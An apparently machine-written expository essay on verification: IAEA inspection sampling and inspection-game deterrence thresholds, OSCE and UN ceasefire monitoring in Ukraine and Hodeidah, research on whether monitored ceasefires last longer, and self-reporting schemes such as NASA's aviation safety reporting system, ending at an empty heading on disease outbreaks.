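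If a state can choose which part of its store to close, the size of that part hardly matters. A corner with room for five cans would serve it as well as one with room for forty. The government could truthfully announce that it had opened 95% of the store, and the chance of detection from 20 checks could still be anything from zero to 68%. The share of sites that inspectors visited is therefore a poor measure of their access unless one also knows who chose which sites they did not visit.

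A right to refuse individual cans after the inspectors have picked them would help the thief just as much, since he would refuse the empty ones, but the inspectors would see the refusal. The IAEA lists obstructing inspectors as a way to conceal a diversion, along with false records and dummy fuel. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA also counted a denial of access as a possible "anomaly", a condition that might result from diversion or that stops inspectors from ruling it out.

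Several inspection methods limit the inspected party's control over what gets checked. At plants that make reactor fuel, the operator sends production data to an electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. The operator therefore commits to its figures before it learns of an inspection. Inspectors may also visit several plants at once, so that one plant can't lend material to another for the count. Random selection can also help when a state wants to keep some items secret. If the state had to fix the position of every can before a lottery decided which 40 stayed closed, the chance of detection would return to 68%.

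These methods matter most for things that people can move. A few cans of plutonium or a lorryload of centrifuges could be removed within hours, but a reactor could not. Inspectors worked at Iran's Bushehr power station in June 2026, but even careful work there could not reveal where the country was keeping its enriched uranium.

Repeated audits don't make up for partial access if the auditor checks the same controls each time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls and notices 80% of the deficiencies in those. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 32% in one audit and 69% over three, assuming the auditor picks the 8 controls at random each time. If the company knows that the same 12 controls always go unchecked, it can leave them deficient indefinitely.

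### How much detection deters

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, warned that the inspected side may tamper with the whole population before anyone draws a sample. He worked at RAND, an American research institute, on the sampling of weapons from assembly lines and of seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Later models treat inspection as a game, in the mathematical sense that each side's best choice depends on the other's. Ordinary statistics is not enough because the inspected party can manipulate the data strategically, as Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) put it in *Inspection games*.

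In the simplest version, a state that complies gets a payoff of zero. It gains $g$ from a violation that nobody detects and loses $b$ if inspectors catch it. They come in any given period with probability $p$, and an inspection detects the violation with probability $\beta$, so the chance of getting caught is $p\beta$. The state's expected payoff from cheating is

$$(1-p\beta)\,g - p\beta\, b$$

Cheating does not pay when this is zero or less, which means

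$$p\beta \ge \frac{g}{g+b}$$

Avenhaus (2004) derives the same threshold for arms control treaties in *Applications of Inspection Games*.

Suppose $g=1$. If the other governments respond firmly and $b=3$, a 25% chance of being caught is enough to deter the state. If they respond weakly and $b=0.25$, the chance must be 80%. In the plutonium store, with an inspection in every period, inspectors would have to check 6 cans if the response is firm and 27 if it is weak. If they inspected in only half the periods, they would have to check 13 cans if the response is firm. If it is weak, no number of cans would be enough, because even a perfect inspection would catch the state only half the time.

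When governments do little about violations, their inspectors need more access. Heavier sanctions can make up for a low probability of detection, but not for a probability of zero. A state that can hide everything in a closed area therefore has no reason to fear sanctions, unless refusing access itself carries a penalty.

Arms control officials have often objected that it is insulting to assume, as these models do, that states may cheat on treaties they have ratified. Avenhaus replies that analysts can't show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating. The objection is more about courtesy than about whether the models are sound, but it does explain why inspectorates avoid discussing any particular state this way.

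If visits are costly and everyone seems to comply, inspectors will be tempted to stop visiting, which gives the inspected parties a reason to cheat again. In many game-theory models of inspection, both sides end up acting at random, so inspections and violations each happen occasionally. Inspectors can do better by announcing how often they will visit and keeping to it even when they find nothing. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that a party facing such a commitment complies for as long as any inspections remain.

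Inspectors have a limited number of visits, and the state can count them. Suppose they have one visit for two months. If they always use it in the same month, the state can safely commit a violation in the other. If the inspectors gain as much from catching a violation as they lose from missing one, then under von Stengel's formula they should visit in the first month with probability one third and otherwise wait. Waiting is more likely because an unused visit remains a threat to the state.

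### Where the assumptions fail

The threshold assumes that a violator can't predict the inspection. Avenhaus tests a related model on ticket inspectors in Munich. A passenger who doesn't pay saves the fare but risks the fine, so the inspectors should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. If the fare were 3 and the fine 60, they would check one passenger in twenty. Munich's real figures came close to the formula. The model also predicts that fines will just cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of it.

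Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time, and that the inspectors did not allow enough for differences in when and how often people travelled. More passengers may also have been honest than the model predicts, because it leaves out moral motives. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is right, but fare dodgers who recognise inspectors in time are in a similar position to a plant that gets a week's notice of an inspection.

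A high detection probability also deters nothing if the state doesn't know about it, as when North Korea underestimated the inspectors' swabs.

A ruler who believes that only a bomb will keep him in power might value it at $g=20$. Even with $b=3$, the threshold is then 87%, which may be more than any inspectorate can achieve. Inspections probably would not deter him, but they could still warn other governments.

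The model also assumes that a violator who gets caught loses what he gained, but sometimes he keeps it. Cheating then brings a certain gain of $g$ and a chance $p\beta$ of losing $b$, so deterrence needs $p\beta \ge g/b$. With $g=1$ and $b=3$, the threshold rises from 25% to 33%. With $b=0.25$ it would be 400%, so no inspection system could deter the violation. A state caught when five cans are missing may still return the plutonium, but one that has built a bomb with it is unlikely to. Late detection can therefore deter much less than early detection, even if it is just as likely.

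### The IAEA's targets

The agency aims to inspect each plant thoroughly enough to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity, even gradually, over an accounting period. It also aims to inspect often enough to notice a sudden removal before the state could make a weapon.

The significant quantity sets $d$ in the sampling formula, as the 8 kg of plutonium did for the store. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, which a state would have to enrich further, the significant quantity is 75 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture and are not the minimum needed for a chain reaction.

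The timing goals are based on estimates of how fast a state could turn material into the metal parts of a bomb if it had already built the necessary plants and tested everything else. The next table lists the estimates from the 2022 glossary alongside the detection goals from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
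| Pure compounds of these, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

On these figures, a state could make its parts from metal in ten days, almost three weeks before the month ended. The goals fit the slower routes better. Iran's 60% uranium, unverified since June 2025, is in the one-month class.

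More frequent visits are not always better. Avenhaus models a plant that gets one thorough inspection at the end of the year, which always reveals any diversion, and lighter visits before that, which may miss it or raise a false alarm. A violating state gains more the longer it goes undetected. If the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain from a full year undetected, the state complies even without the lighter visits, and they only add false alarms. The lighter visits become useful when the loss is smaller, so here too a weak response to violations increases the need for inspections.

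When sampling, the agency chooses a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%. The actual probability can be lower because instruments sometimes fail to identify a falsified item. A single check at 20% would fall short of the 25% threshold in the example with firm sanctions, but four independent checks at that level would have a 59% chance of finding a gap that stayed open through all four.

The IAEA can choose its detection probability, but it has no control over how much a government values a bomb and little over how other states will respond to one. Its glossary calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and sensibly claims only that better detection should increase it.

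Where the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it may accept longer detection times and do less at some declared plants, because low-enriched uranium taken from a declared store is of little use for a bomb without a secret plant to enrich it further. Wide access to the country can therefore replace some of the effort at declared sites. If a state stops inspectors from looking for secret plants, every gap at its declared plants becomes more worrying.

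Critics argue that the significant quantities are too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. If the plutonium figure were 1 kg, a thief would need only one can from the store of 100. Checking 20 cans would then give a 20% chance of detecting the theft, and a 90% chance would require checking 90 cans instead of 37. Whether or not the critics are right about the physics of small bombs, a detection probability has to be interpreted in relation to the amount it refers to.

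### Most alarms can be false

Inspectors also raise false alarms about states that have done nothing wrong. This can happen when an instrument drifts, a clerk copies a figure wrongly, or dust from another laboratory gets onto a swab. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that the inspector and the state both want to avoid false alarms, a shared interest that a model of pure conflict cannot capture.

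False alarms weaken deterrence too. If an honest state faces a chance $\alpha$ of a false accusation in each period and loses $f$ when it happens, honesty is worth $-\alpha f$ instead of zero. The detection threshold rises to

$$p\beta \ge \frac{g+\alpha f}{g+b}$$

With $g=1$, $b=3$, $f=2$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the figure is 27.5% instead of 25%. This increase is small, but it would be large for a state that expected to be accused whatever it did.

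The greater difficulty is knowing what an alarm means. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites, of which 1% are in violation. Their test detects 90% of violations and gives a false alarm at 5% of honest sites. It will raise 9 alarms at the 10 guilty sites and about 50 at the 990 honest ones. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{9}{9+49.5} \approx 15\%$$

A test that is right about 95% of the time is therefore wrong about most of the sites it flags, because compliant sites are far more common than violating ones. A body that published all 58 or so alarms as violations would falsely accuse about 50 parties and soon lose its credibility.

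A stricter test would raise the share of alarms that are real. The IAEA's 2001 edition put the usual false-alarm probability at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. At 1%, 48% of the alarms would be real if detection stayed at 90%. But detection would probably fall, since a test that flags fewer small discrepancies also misses more real violations.

Other evidence also changes how likely an alarm is to be real. If intelligence had already put the chance of a violation at one site at 10%, an alarm there from the original test would be 67% likely to be real. The same laboratory result can therefore justify different conclusions about two countries, which is awkward for an agency that has to treat its members alike.

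The best remedy is usually to return to every site that raised an alarm and apply a second test. If that test has the same error rates as the first, about 8 guilty sites and 2 or 3 honest ones would fail again, and 77% of the sites that failed twice would be guilty. This works only if the second test can go wrong for different reasons. Rerunning a contaminated swab through the same machine would mostly reproduce the first mistake. Inspectors may need to interview the operator, measure other cans or sample the waste, and each of these takes access that the first check did not require.

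A government that allows routine checks but refuses return visits can leave inspectors with an alarm that is more likely to be false than true.

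## What ceasefire monitors see, and whether it restrains the parties

Ceasefire monitors can't sample from a known total, as inspectors can when they check the cans in a plutonium store, because nobody knows in advance how many shots soldiers will fire, or where. The OSCE's mission in Ukraine tried to count them anyway. *Presence without Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, 2025) puts the mission's tally at more than 1.5 million ceasefire violations between 2016 and 2021.

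The mission was not designed to monitor a ceasefire. Its mandate, which also asked monitors to encourage dialogue, predated the war in the east, and the ceasefire came only with the Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015. The OSCE's 57 members added ceasefire monitoring to the mission's work without rewriting the mandate because they feared they would never all agree on a new text. Neither the mandate nor the Minsk agreements defined a ceasefire violation or the line between the two sides, so the monitors had to check that heavy weapons had left an area whose boundary was in dispute. Towards the end, the mission employed more than 1,300 people, almost 700 of them monitors, from 44 countries.

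### From patrol to daily report

A patrol normally went out by day in armoured vehicles. It might visit a village near the front, a weapons store or a crossing point where civilians queued to get to the other side. Soldiers or fighters at a checkpoint could delay it or turn it back. One edition of the OSCE's *Daily report* records that the "armed formations", the mission's term for the Russian-backed forces, turned monitors back near two places in the Luhansk region and delayed them near a third.

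The monitors often heard firing without seeing it. They logged their own position, what they had heard or seen, and its rough direction and distance. If they could tell, they added the type of weapon and whether an explosion was "outgoing", from a gun nearby, or an "impact", but usually they could not. Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM records almost 800 ceasefire violations over four days* (2021) reports that, of 110 explosions in the Donetsk region just after 23 December 2021, the mission classed 3 as impacts, 12 as outgoing and 95 as undetermined.

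Staff then combined the entries from all the patrols and sensors, leaving out incidents they could not corroborate. The published report compared each region's total with that of the previous period. Another edition of the OSCE's *Daily report* listed 842 violations in Donetsk, including 78 explosions, down from 1,463 violations in the previous period. The mission had published at least 2,887 reports by the time it stopped monitoring in March 2022.

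Monitors also dealt directly with both armies. A joint centre of Ukrainian and Russian officers recorded violations and coordinated responses until the Russians left it in 2017. When engineers had to repair a water main between the lines, the monitors arranged a "window of silence", in which both sides held their fire. *Localized Ceasefires* (2025) notes that such arrangements were not part of the original mandate.

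### What the counts can show

The mission recorded 299,633 violations in 2019 and 134,767 in 2020, according to the Kyiv Post, and almost 94,000 in 2021, according to UATV (2022). Given the six-year total, the average for 2016 to 2018 must have been more than 320,000 a year.

Most of the fall in 2020 came when a new truce began on 27 July and the average dropped from 623 violations a day to 33. The mission was watching the same front with much the same staff and equipment before and after that date. Both sides could evidently restrain their troops when they chose to, but the presence of monitors had not been enough to make them do so earlier. The restraint also faded while monitoring continued, and the 2021 total works out at about 257 violations a day.

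A change in the number of recorded violations can also mean very little. The mission recorded 1,697 violations in the two weeks to 7 February 2021, up from 966 in the two weeks before. But 464 of them came on one day, and the mission judged that most of those came from a live-fire exercise (Ukrinform, *OSCE SMM's freedom of movement restricted 22 times over past two weeks*, 2021). The total also counts a burst of rifle fire the same as a shell. Only about one in eighty of the violations in 2021 was an explosion that the mission could attribute to artillery, mortars, tanks or rocket launchers, the weapons that the Minsk agreements were supposed to have removed from the front.

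The mission had less access to areas outside government control than to the government side. In 2020 its movement was restricted almost 850 times, not counting restrictions due to mines and unexploded shells, and 96% of these cases were in areas outside government control (Ukrinform, *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year*, 2021). In 2021 there were 851 restrictions. Access to the border between Ukraine and Russia was worse. The first Minsk agreement provided for monitoring there, but the second dropped it. A separate OSCE mission watched two crossing points until 2021, while some 400 km of the border remained under Russian control. Troops and weapons could cross that stretch with little chance of a monitor seeing them, and more patrols in the areas open to monitors would not have helped much.

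### Seeing at night and from a distance

Unarmed monitors could see little after dark and could not safely stay close to the fighting. The governments that had lent them became more cautious after a member of the mission died in April 2017. Some limited where their monitors could go, and a few monitors were ordered to turn back while on patrol. Because the mission was civilian, more deaths might have ended it.

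Keeping people out of danger was one of the main reasons the mission adopted remote sensing, according to ZIF, a German centre for peace operations. Fixed cameras ran day and night where fighting was frequent, and in both 2020 and 2021 they registered up to a third of all recorded violations. Drones could fly past a checkpoint that had stopped a patrol, and could also observe violations at night. Satellite images revealed slower changes, such as military positions moving forward.

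Acoustic sensors detect explosions outside any camera's view. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so if one sensor picks up an explosion a second before another does, the explosion was about 340 metres closer to it. Comparing the arrival times at three or more sensors usually gives a location. *Widening the ceasefire toolkit*, by Dando, Egeland and Schutte, applies the same idea to vibrations in the ground. It draws on real-time monitoring of the war in 2022 by NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute, and finds that the method reliably detects and locates artillery and missile explosions, even far behind a front line. Knowing where a shell landed does not by itself show where it was fired from.

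The parties soon began interfering with the mission's equipment. In 2021 the mission recorded 2,386 cases of signal interference. During the two weeks in early 2021 that included the live-fire exercise, it suspected jamming of its drones 33 times, on both sides of the line, and people shot at the drones four times. The parties, especially the Russian-backed forces, also interfered with its cameras. The equipment that still worked produced more data than the staff could easily store and analyse.

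A new ceasefire in Ukraine would probably need sensors even more, because the front is now more than 1,000 km long. In *Enabling Peace* (2026), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy expects technology to reduce the number of human monitors needed but not to replace them. Better sensors raise the chance of noticing a violation, but in *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, Verjee and Sticher conclude from the earlier mission that this need not improve compliance. They also warn that equipment tempts a mission to chase every shot instead of concentrating on the violations that matter.

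### Facts without blame

The mission did not say who had broken the ceasefire. "We do not conduct investigations, but report on facts," OSCE (2021) wrote in a status report. Sometimes the facts clearly implicated one side. After rockets hit Mariupol in January 2015, monitors studied the craters and reported that the fire had come from separatist-controlled areas, but left readers to conclude who was responsible.

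The monitors showed this restraint partly because attribution was not in their mandate, and Russia could have blocked the mission's next extension if they had started naming culprits. They also depended on the goodwill of armed men at every checkpoint, and their evidence was often poor, as the 95 undetermined explosions suggest. Critics tend to overlook that monitors moved more freely on the government's side, so they were better placed to detect Ukrainian fire than separatist fire. A published tally of blame could therefore have penalised the side that gave them more access.

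Verjee and Sticher think monitoring in Ukraine was weaker because the mission did not say who had violated the ceasefire. Western governments mostly condemned the separatists, Russia and its allies condemned Ukraine, and neither camp had to confront a finding against its own side. Verjee and Sticher argue that condemnation from a violator's allies would have carried more weight. *Ceasefire monitoring under fire* (Verjee, 2022) had already listed the inability to attribute responsibility among the mission's main limitations. Friedrich and Mackiewicz quote Verjee as conceding that attribution would probably have made the mission's work harder, though it might have shown the parties that violations had consequences.

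Both camps have a point, but they tend to treat attribution as all or nothing. Nobody could have established who committed each of 300,000 violations a year. A mission could have investigated the few dozen worst incidents and published its confidence in each finding, but it would still have needed the consent of Russia, which was arming one side and had its own nationals among the monitors. Many people in the mission suspected the Russian monitors of spying, while Russia accused local staff of passing information to the Ukrainian army. Under those conditions, the only possible mission was probably one that named nobody.

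### The mission in Hodeidah

The UN's mission in Hodeidah had a smaller area to monitor and even less freedom to do so. The Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, control this Red Sea port, where much of Yemen's imported food and aid arrives. In December 2018 they and Yemen's internationally recognised government agreed in Stockholm on a ceasefire there. Both were to withdraw their forces from the city and from three ports, and "local security forces" would take over. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *A Forgotten Mission* explains that the government took this phrase to mean the security services from before the war, while the Houthis took it to mean their own men. The monitors, who arrived in 2019, had to check compliance with a clause that the two sides interpreted in opposite ways.

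For *Watchdogs of Pause*, a study from the same institute, Palik (2021) interviewed monitoring officers and local Yemenis. She found that the poor quality of the agreement and a perception of bias hampered the monitors. The mission worked closely with the UN's envoy to Yemen, and accusations of partiality against him extended to the mission. Above all, the Houthis were in the stronger position and prevented the monitors from carrying out their mandate. Palik did not compare this mission with one that could move freely, so her study explains why the monitors saw so little but doesn't show how much they would have achieved if they had seen more.

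The restrictions continued, and in July 2025 the UN Security Council again complained, in *Security Council resolution 2786* (2025), that the Houthis were hindering patrols. The UN reported about 100 violations a day between June 2024 and May 2025, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council extends Yemen ceasefire mission amid rising Red Sea hostility* (2025). The Houthis had also detained UN staff from time to time since 2021 and still held some in January 2026, according to Gulf News' *UN votes to end mission in Yemeni city of Hodeida* (2026).

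On 27 January the Council voted 13 to none, with Russia and China abstaining, to close the mission on 31 March. The American delegate said that Houthi obstruction had left it "without a purpose", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of UN Mission to Support Hudaydah Agreement* (2026). Russia and China replied that it had kept the parties in contact and helped to stabilise the city. Denmark voted for closure but, according to the Gulf News report, claimed that the mission had "actively deterred and prevented a return to full scale conflict". When the mission closed, it passed its remaining tasks to the envoy's office. *بعثة الأمم المتحدة بالحديدة تنقل مهماتها لمكتب غروندبرغ* (2026), in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, noted that the promised withdrawal of forces had never taken place.

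Denmark's claim is hard to check. That August, members of the Council warned that the danger of full-scale war in Yemen was at its worst in four years (Arab News, *Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia, Red Sea risk regional war*, 2026). The warning was about Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia and on shipping, which a few monitors in Hodeidah could hardly have prevented, so its timing is only weak evidence that the monitors had been restraining the parties.

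### Do monitored ceasefires last longer?

Studying a single mission can't show whether monitoring works, so researchers compare many ceasefires. In theory, monitors can make violations riskier by exposing them, make it harder to prepare an attack in secret, and establish that a shot was an accident before the other side retaliates.

The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna did the best-known work on this. In *Peace Time* (2004) she studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states after 1946 and asked how long each one lasted. Her method was a hazard model, which in simplified form is

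$$h(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta m + \gamma x}$$

Here $h(t)$ is the risk that war resumes at time $t$ if peace has held until then, and $h_0(t)$ is the baseline risk. The variable $m$ is 1 if international personnel are present and 0 if not, and $x$ stands for other influences, such as how much the war cost and whether one side won outright. Monitors multiply the risk by $e^{\beta}$. If that factor were 0.4, a ceasefire with a 10% chance of collapsing each year would have a 4% chance, and its chance of surviving ten years would rise from 35% to 66%.

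Fortna found in a study of 48 ceasefires that peace lasted longer where international personnel had deployed, and also where the parties had agreed on demilitarised zones or joint commissions to settle disputes. Several of the ceasefires come from the wars between Israel and its neighbours, so they provide less evidence than 48 unrelated cases would. Her *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) covers about ninety pauses in civil wars between 1989 and 1999. Even by its cautious estimates, peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war by more than half. Many of these missions included armed troops, however, so the finding doesn't establish that unarmed monitors would do as well.

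Newer datasets include far more ceasefires. Palik, Rustad and Methi (2020) counted 2,107 between 1989 and 2018, about a third of which formally provided for monitoring. Verjee (2025), in *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring*, cites Clayton (2025) for the finding that the presence of outside monitors is the factor most strongly correlated with how long ceasefires last.

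The correlation between monitoring provisions and ceasefire duration should be interpreted cautiously because the data include both pauses of a few hours and permanent agreements. Nobody sends monitors to a truce meant to last only a few days, so some of the difference in duration reflects how long the ceasefires were intended to last. Some agreements also provide for monitoring missions that never deploy, so a provision doesn't show that monitors were present.

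The larger problem is that governments don't send monitors at random. In a hypothetical set of 100 ceasefires, 50 are between parties committed to peace, and 80% of these last. The other 50 are between parties that are not committed, and 20% of these last. If monitors go to 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, and have no effect, 34 of the 50 monitored ceasefires (68%) will last, compared with 16 of the 50 unmonitored ones (32%). Comparing these rates would wrongly suggest that monitoring more than doubled a ceasefire's chance of lasting.

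The bias can also make helpful monitors appear harmful. If monitors went to 40 of the uncommitted pairs and 10 of the committed ones, and raised each of those ceasefires' chance of lasting by 20 percentage points, 26 of the 50 monitored ceasefires would last, compared with 34 of the unmonitored ones.

Fortna's civil-war research suggests that peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases, which would make a simple comparison understate their effect. Practitioners often have the opposite impression. Buchanan and colleagues write that monitoring is least likely to function in the volatile places that most need it. Both views may be right. Outsiders might favour wars with visible obstacles to a settlement, such as neither side having won, but manage to deploy only where the leaders privately want peace. Researchers can control for how a war ended, but no dataset records leaders' private intentions,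 which influence both whether a government admits monitors and whether it keeps the ceasefire. The statistical evidence makes it unlikely that monitors are generally useless, but their true effect could be well below the published estimates.

### How monitoring can help a violator

Verjee accepts the correlation and examines how monitors affect the parties day to day. He helped set up oversight of South Sudan's ceasefire before the country's government expelled him. Drawing on archives and about 100 interviews, he argues that monitoring can prompt violations as well as prevent them.

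One of his mechanisms is signalling. Once monitors record and circulate every incident, a party can use a violation to send a message to the other side or to foreign governments. This fits an account from one of Friedrich and Mackiewicz's interviewees in Ukraine, who said that Russia would often step up the fighting before meetings of the group that negotiated over the Minsk agreements. But armies also use force to gain leverage when nobody is monitoring, so the example illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for it.

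A party may also violate a ceasefire to test what the monitors can detect. A commander could fire a few rounds from a wood outside camera range and check whether they appear in the next daily report. If they don't, he has found a safe place to fire from. If they do, he can wait to see whether any government protests, which Verjee calls checking for audience costs. A party may also use violations to influence how the monitors operate. Verjee's chapter presents these ideas as theory and includes no case studies.

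Verjee's work on reporting rests on more evidence. The OSCE's Kosovo Verification Mission monitored a ceasefire between Yugoslav forces and the Kosovo Liberation Army in 1998 and 1999. After arranging the release of eight captured Yugoslav soldiers, it reported that it expected the army to send its reinforcements back to barracks. The ceasefire terms contained no such demand, so the monitors had created a new expectation that the army could meet or defy. In March 1999, after monitors had escorted an aid convoy, Yugoslav police threatened to obstruct later ones. Verjee suggests that by putting the threat in a national report, the mission may have shown the police an easy way to get its attention.

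Reports also reveal how little monitors can see or do. When fighters in South Sudan turned monitors away from a camp in 2022, the report disclosed that nobody had visited it for 20 months and that a letter of complaint had gone unanswered. Any other commander could read this and judge what would happen if he closed his own camp. Even a favorable report can reveal the monitors' standards. In January 1999 the Kosovo mission reported full cooperation at three inspections, which showed the Yugoslav army how thorough an inspection had to be to satisfy the mission.

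Verjee studied press releases from ceasefire monitors in Sri Lanka and Kosovo. He found that the monitors did more than condemn violations and used a range of rhetorical devices to try to persuade the parties. This finding doesn't show whether the parties changed course.

His example of resistance to surveillance is Ukraine. Drones give the parties something new to jam or shoot down, and jamming or shooting one down is itself a breach. He and Sticher also write that a party can instead show it means to keep the ceasefire by leaving drones and cameras alone.

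These cases show that monitoring creates opportunities for violators. They don't show how often anyone used those opportunities, and Verjee says that an opportunity need not lead to action. They also can't show whether monitoring prompts more violations than it prevents. His argument is compatible with Fortna's results, because monitoring can help on average across many ceasefires and still do harm in some. But it does challenge the common assumption that a weak mission is at worst ineffective.

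### Building confidence or policing

Buchanan and colleagues argue that monitoring is better suited to building confidence and channels of communication than to policing violations, and that it works best when the parties own the process. A mission of that kind would publish fewer tallies and spend more time getting officers from both sides to settle incidents together, which would give a violator less to exploit.

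The windows of silence in Ukraine support the view that communication between the parties helps restrain them. Both sides needed water and electricity, and monitors who could talk to both arranged local pauses in the fighting, whereas the Minsk agreements had failed to stop it along the whole front. The joint centre of Ukrainian and Russian officers is evidence against this view, or at least shows its limits. It was the sort of body that supporters of this approach recommend, but it lost half its purpose when Russia withdrew. Communication helps parties who would rather keep a truce but fear each other, but does little to restrain a party that expects to gain from fighting.

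A mission that never says who fired, or why, is less able to build confidence between the parties as well as to deter violations. Suppose a shell lands on an army's position and its commander thinks a deliberate attack 60% likely. If monitors who are right nine times in ten tell him it was an accident, his estimate should fall to about 14%, and he may decide not to shoot back. If they tell him only that they heard one undetermined explosion, his estimate stays at 60%.

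A monitoring mission does not have to publish its findings. The Kosovo mission kept its daily reports confidential, and private findings are less useful as propaganda. Verjee and Sticher propose combining public and private approaches in Ukraine. Monitors would publicly name the party responsible for a violation wherever possible, and a joint commission of officers from both sides would deal with minor incidents before they escalate.

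## Who reports to the body, and why many stay silent

Patrols and inspectors can't be everywhere, so monitoring bodies also depend on reports from people who know about an event. Sometimes only the violator knows. If a factory spills chemicals into a river at night, its managers can report the spill or keep quiet and hope that nobody traces it to them.

### When it pays to report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out what such a violator would do if only money mattered. Inspectors catch the violator with probability $p$ and impose a fine $F$, so silence costs $pF$ on average. The authority charges a smaller fine $R$ to anyone who reports, and does not inspect them. The violator will report if

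$$R \le pF$$

If the fine is 100 and the chance of getting caught is 25%, violators will report themselves as long as the fine for a self-reported violation is at most 25.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 factories have spilled something, inspectors check a quarter of all factories, and the fine for a spill they find is 100. Without self-reporting, inspectors make 250 visits. If the authority lowers the fine to 25 for factories that report themselves, all 200 violators report, and inspectors check only a quarter of the other 800, which takes 200 visits. A spill still costs a factory 25 on average, so the offer does not encourage more spills. Kaplow and Shavell prove that adding self-reporting in this way to any inspection scheme lowers its cost without changing behaviour. They credit Arun Malik with an independent analysis of self-reporting, *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating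 Stochastic Pollution* (1993).

In an ideal self-reporting scheme, every violator reports and pays a small fine, so inspectors visit only innocent factories. The visits are still necessary because without them violators would have no reason to report.

Real violators usually lose more than the fine. Once a spill becomes known, neighbours may sue and customers may leave. Call this extra loss $L$, and assume that it is the same whether the factory reports the spill or an inspector discovers it. Reporting then costs $R+L$ for certain, while silence costs $F+L$ with probability $p$, so the violator reports if

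$$R + L \le p\,(F+L)$$

With $F=100$ and $L=30$, even a complete waiver of the fine ($R=0$) makes reporting worthwhile only if $p$ is at least $30/130$, or about 0.23. If $p$ is 0.1, the factory loses 13 on average by staying silent and 30 by reporting, so the authority would have to pay it 17 to report. A safe harbour, a promise of reduced or no penalty for those who report in time, therefore works only if there is a real chance that someone else will discover the violation.

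The authority can also change the other numbers. If it raised the fine to 1,000, the necessary chance of discovery would fall to about 3%. If it kept reports confidential, so that reporting cost the factory only 5 while discovery still cost 130, the necessary chance would be about 4%. Some laws punish the failure to report separately. In the United States, a driver who fails to report an accident may be committing a crime, and a company that does not report a release of hazardous substances can face a fine on top of any penalty for the release.

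Confidentiality also withholds information from people who live by the river and would like to know what is in it. *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* models this case and finds a trade-off between getting firms to report truthfully and deterring them from polluting. A low charge for reported emissions encourages more honest reports but also makes polluting cheaper.

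The simple model leaves out two other reasons for silence. Managers may fear that one report will bring inspectors who discover something worse. They may also avoid learning about violations, since a factory without leak detectors will find few leaks to report. Rules that require reporting may therefore also need to require monitoring.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew came dangerously close to a mountain on the approach to Washington. Six weeks later a TWA airliner hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* indicates that United had shared its warning only within the company. But according to AOPA, an American pilots' association, United reported the incident to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which didn't know what to do with the information. Either way, pilots at other airlines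 did not learn of the incident in time.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in May 1975. Since April 1976, NASA has received the reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA does not license or punish pilots, so it can act as an intermediary between them and the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report mistakes and hazards to it.

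In return, the FAA waives the fine or licence suspension for a violation, although it may still record the violation. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations, such as straying from an assigned altitude by mistake. The person must show that they sent the report within ten days of the violation or of when they should have known about it, and the FAA must not have found them in violation during the previous five years. The waiver also excludes accidents, cases that reveal a lack of competence, and crimes such as flying drunk.

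The incentives fit the model well, because reporting carries no penalty and the reporter's name stays secret. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude knows that a controller may have seen it on radar, and filing a short form can spare the pilot a penalty if the error is discovered. The waiver gives a mechanic less reason to report a mistake that nobody else could notice, so the reports probably over-represent errors that others could detect.

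NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, or 106,087 that year. Reports can rise because more people learn about the waiver, and they fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the growth does not mean that flying has become more dangerous. NASA called the 2023 figures a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. That may be true, but a rise is ambiguous, as it is with counts of ceasefire violations. A reference entry, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, notes that people often mistake the reports for a statistically valid dataset.

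Reports are much better at revealing that a hazard exists, because one report may be enough to do that. In 2023 someone noticed that two charts gave different directions for the circuit that aircraft fly while waiting near a radio beacon. NASA passed the report on, and an FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and set a date to correct it. NASA's programme director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the reports also led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight.

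### Outbreaks that governments may not announce

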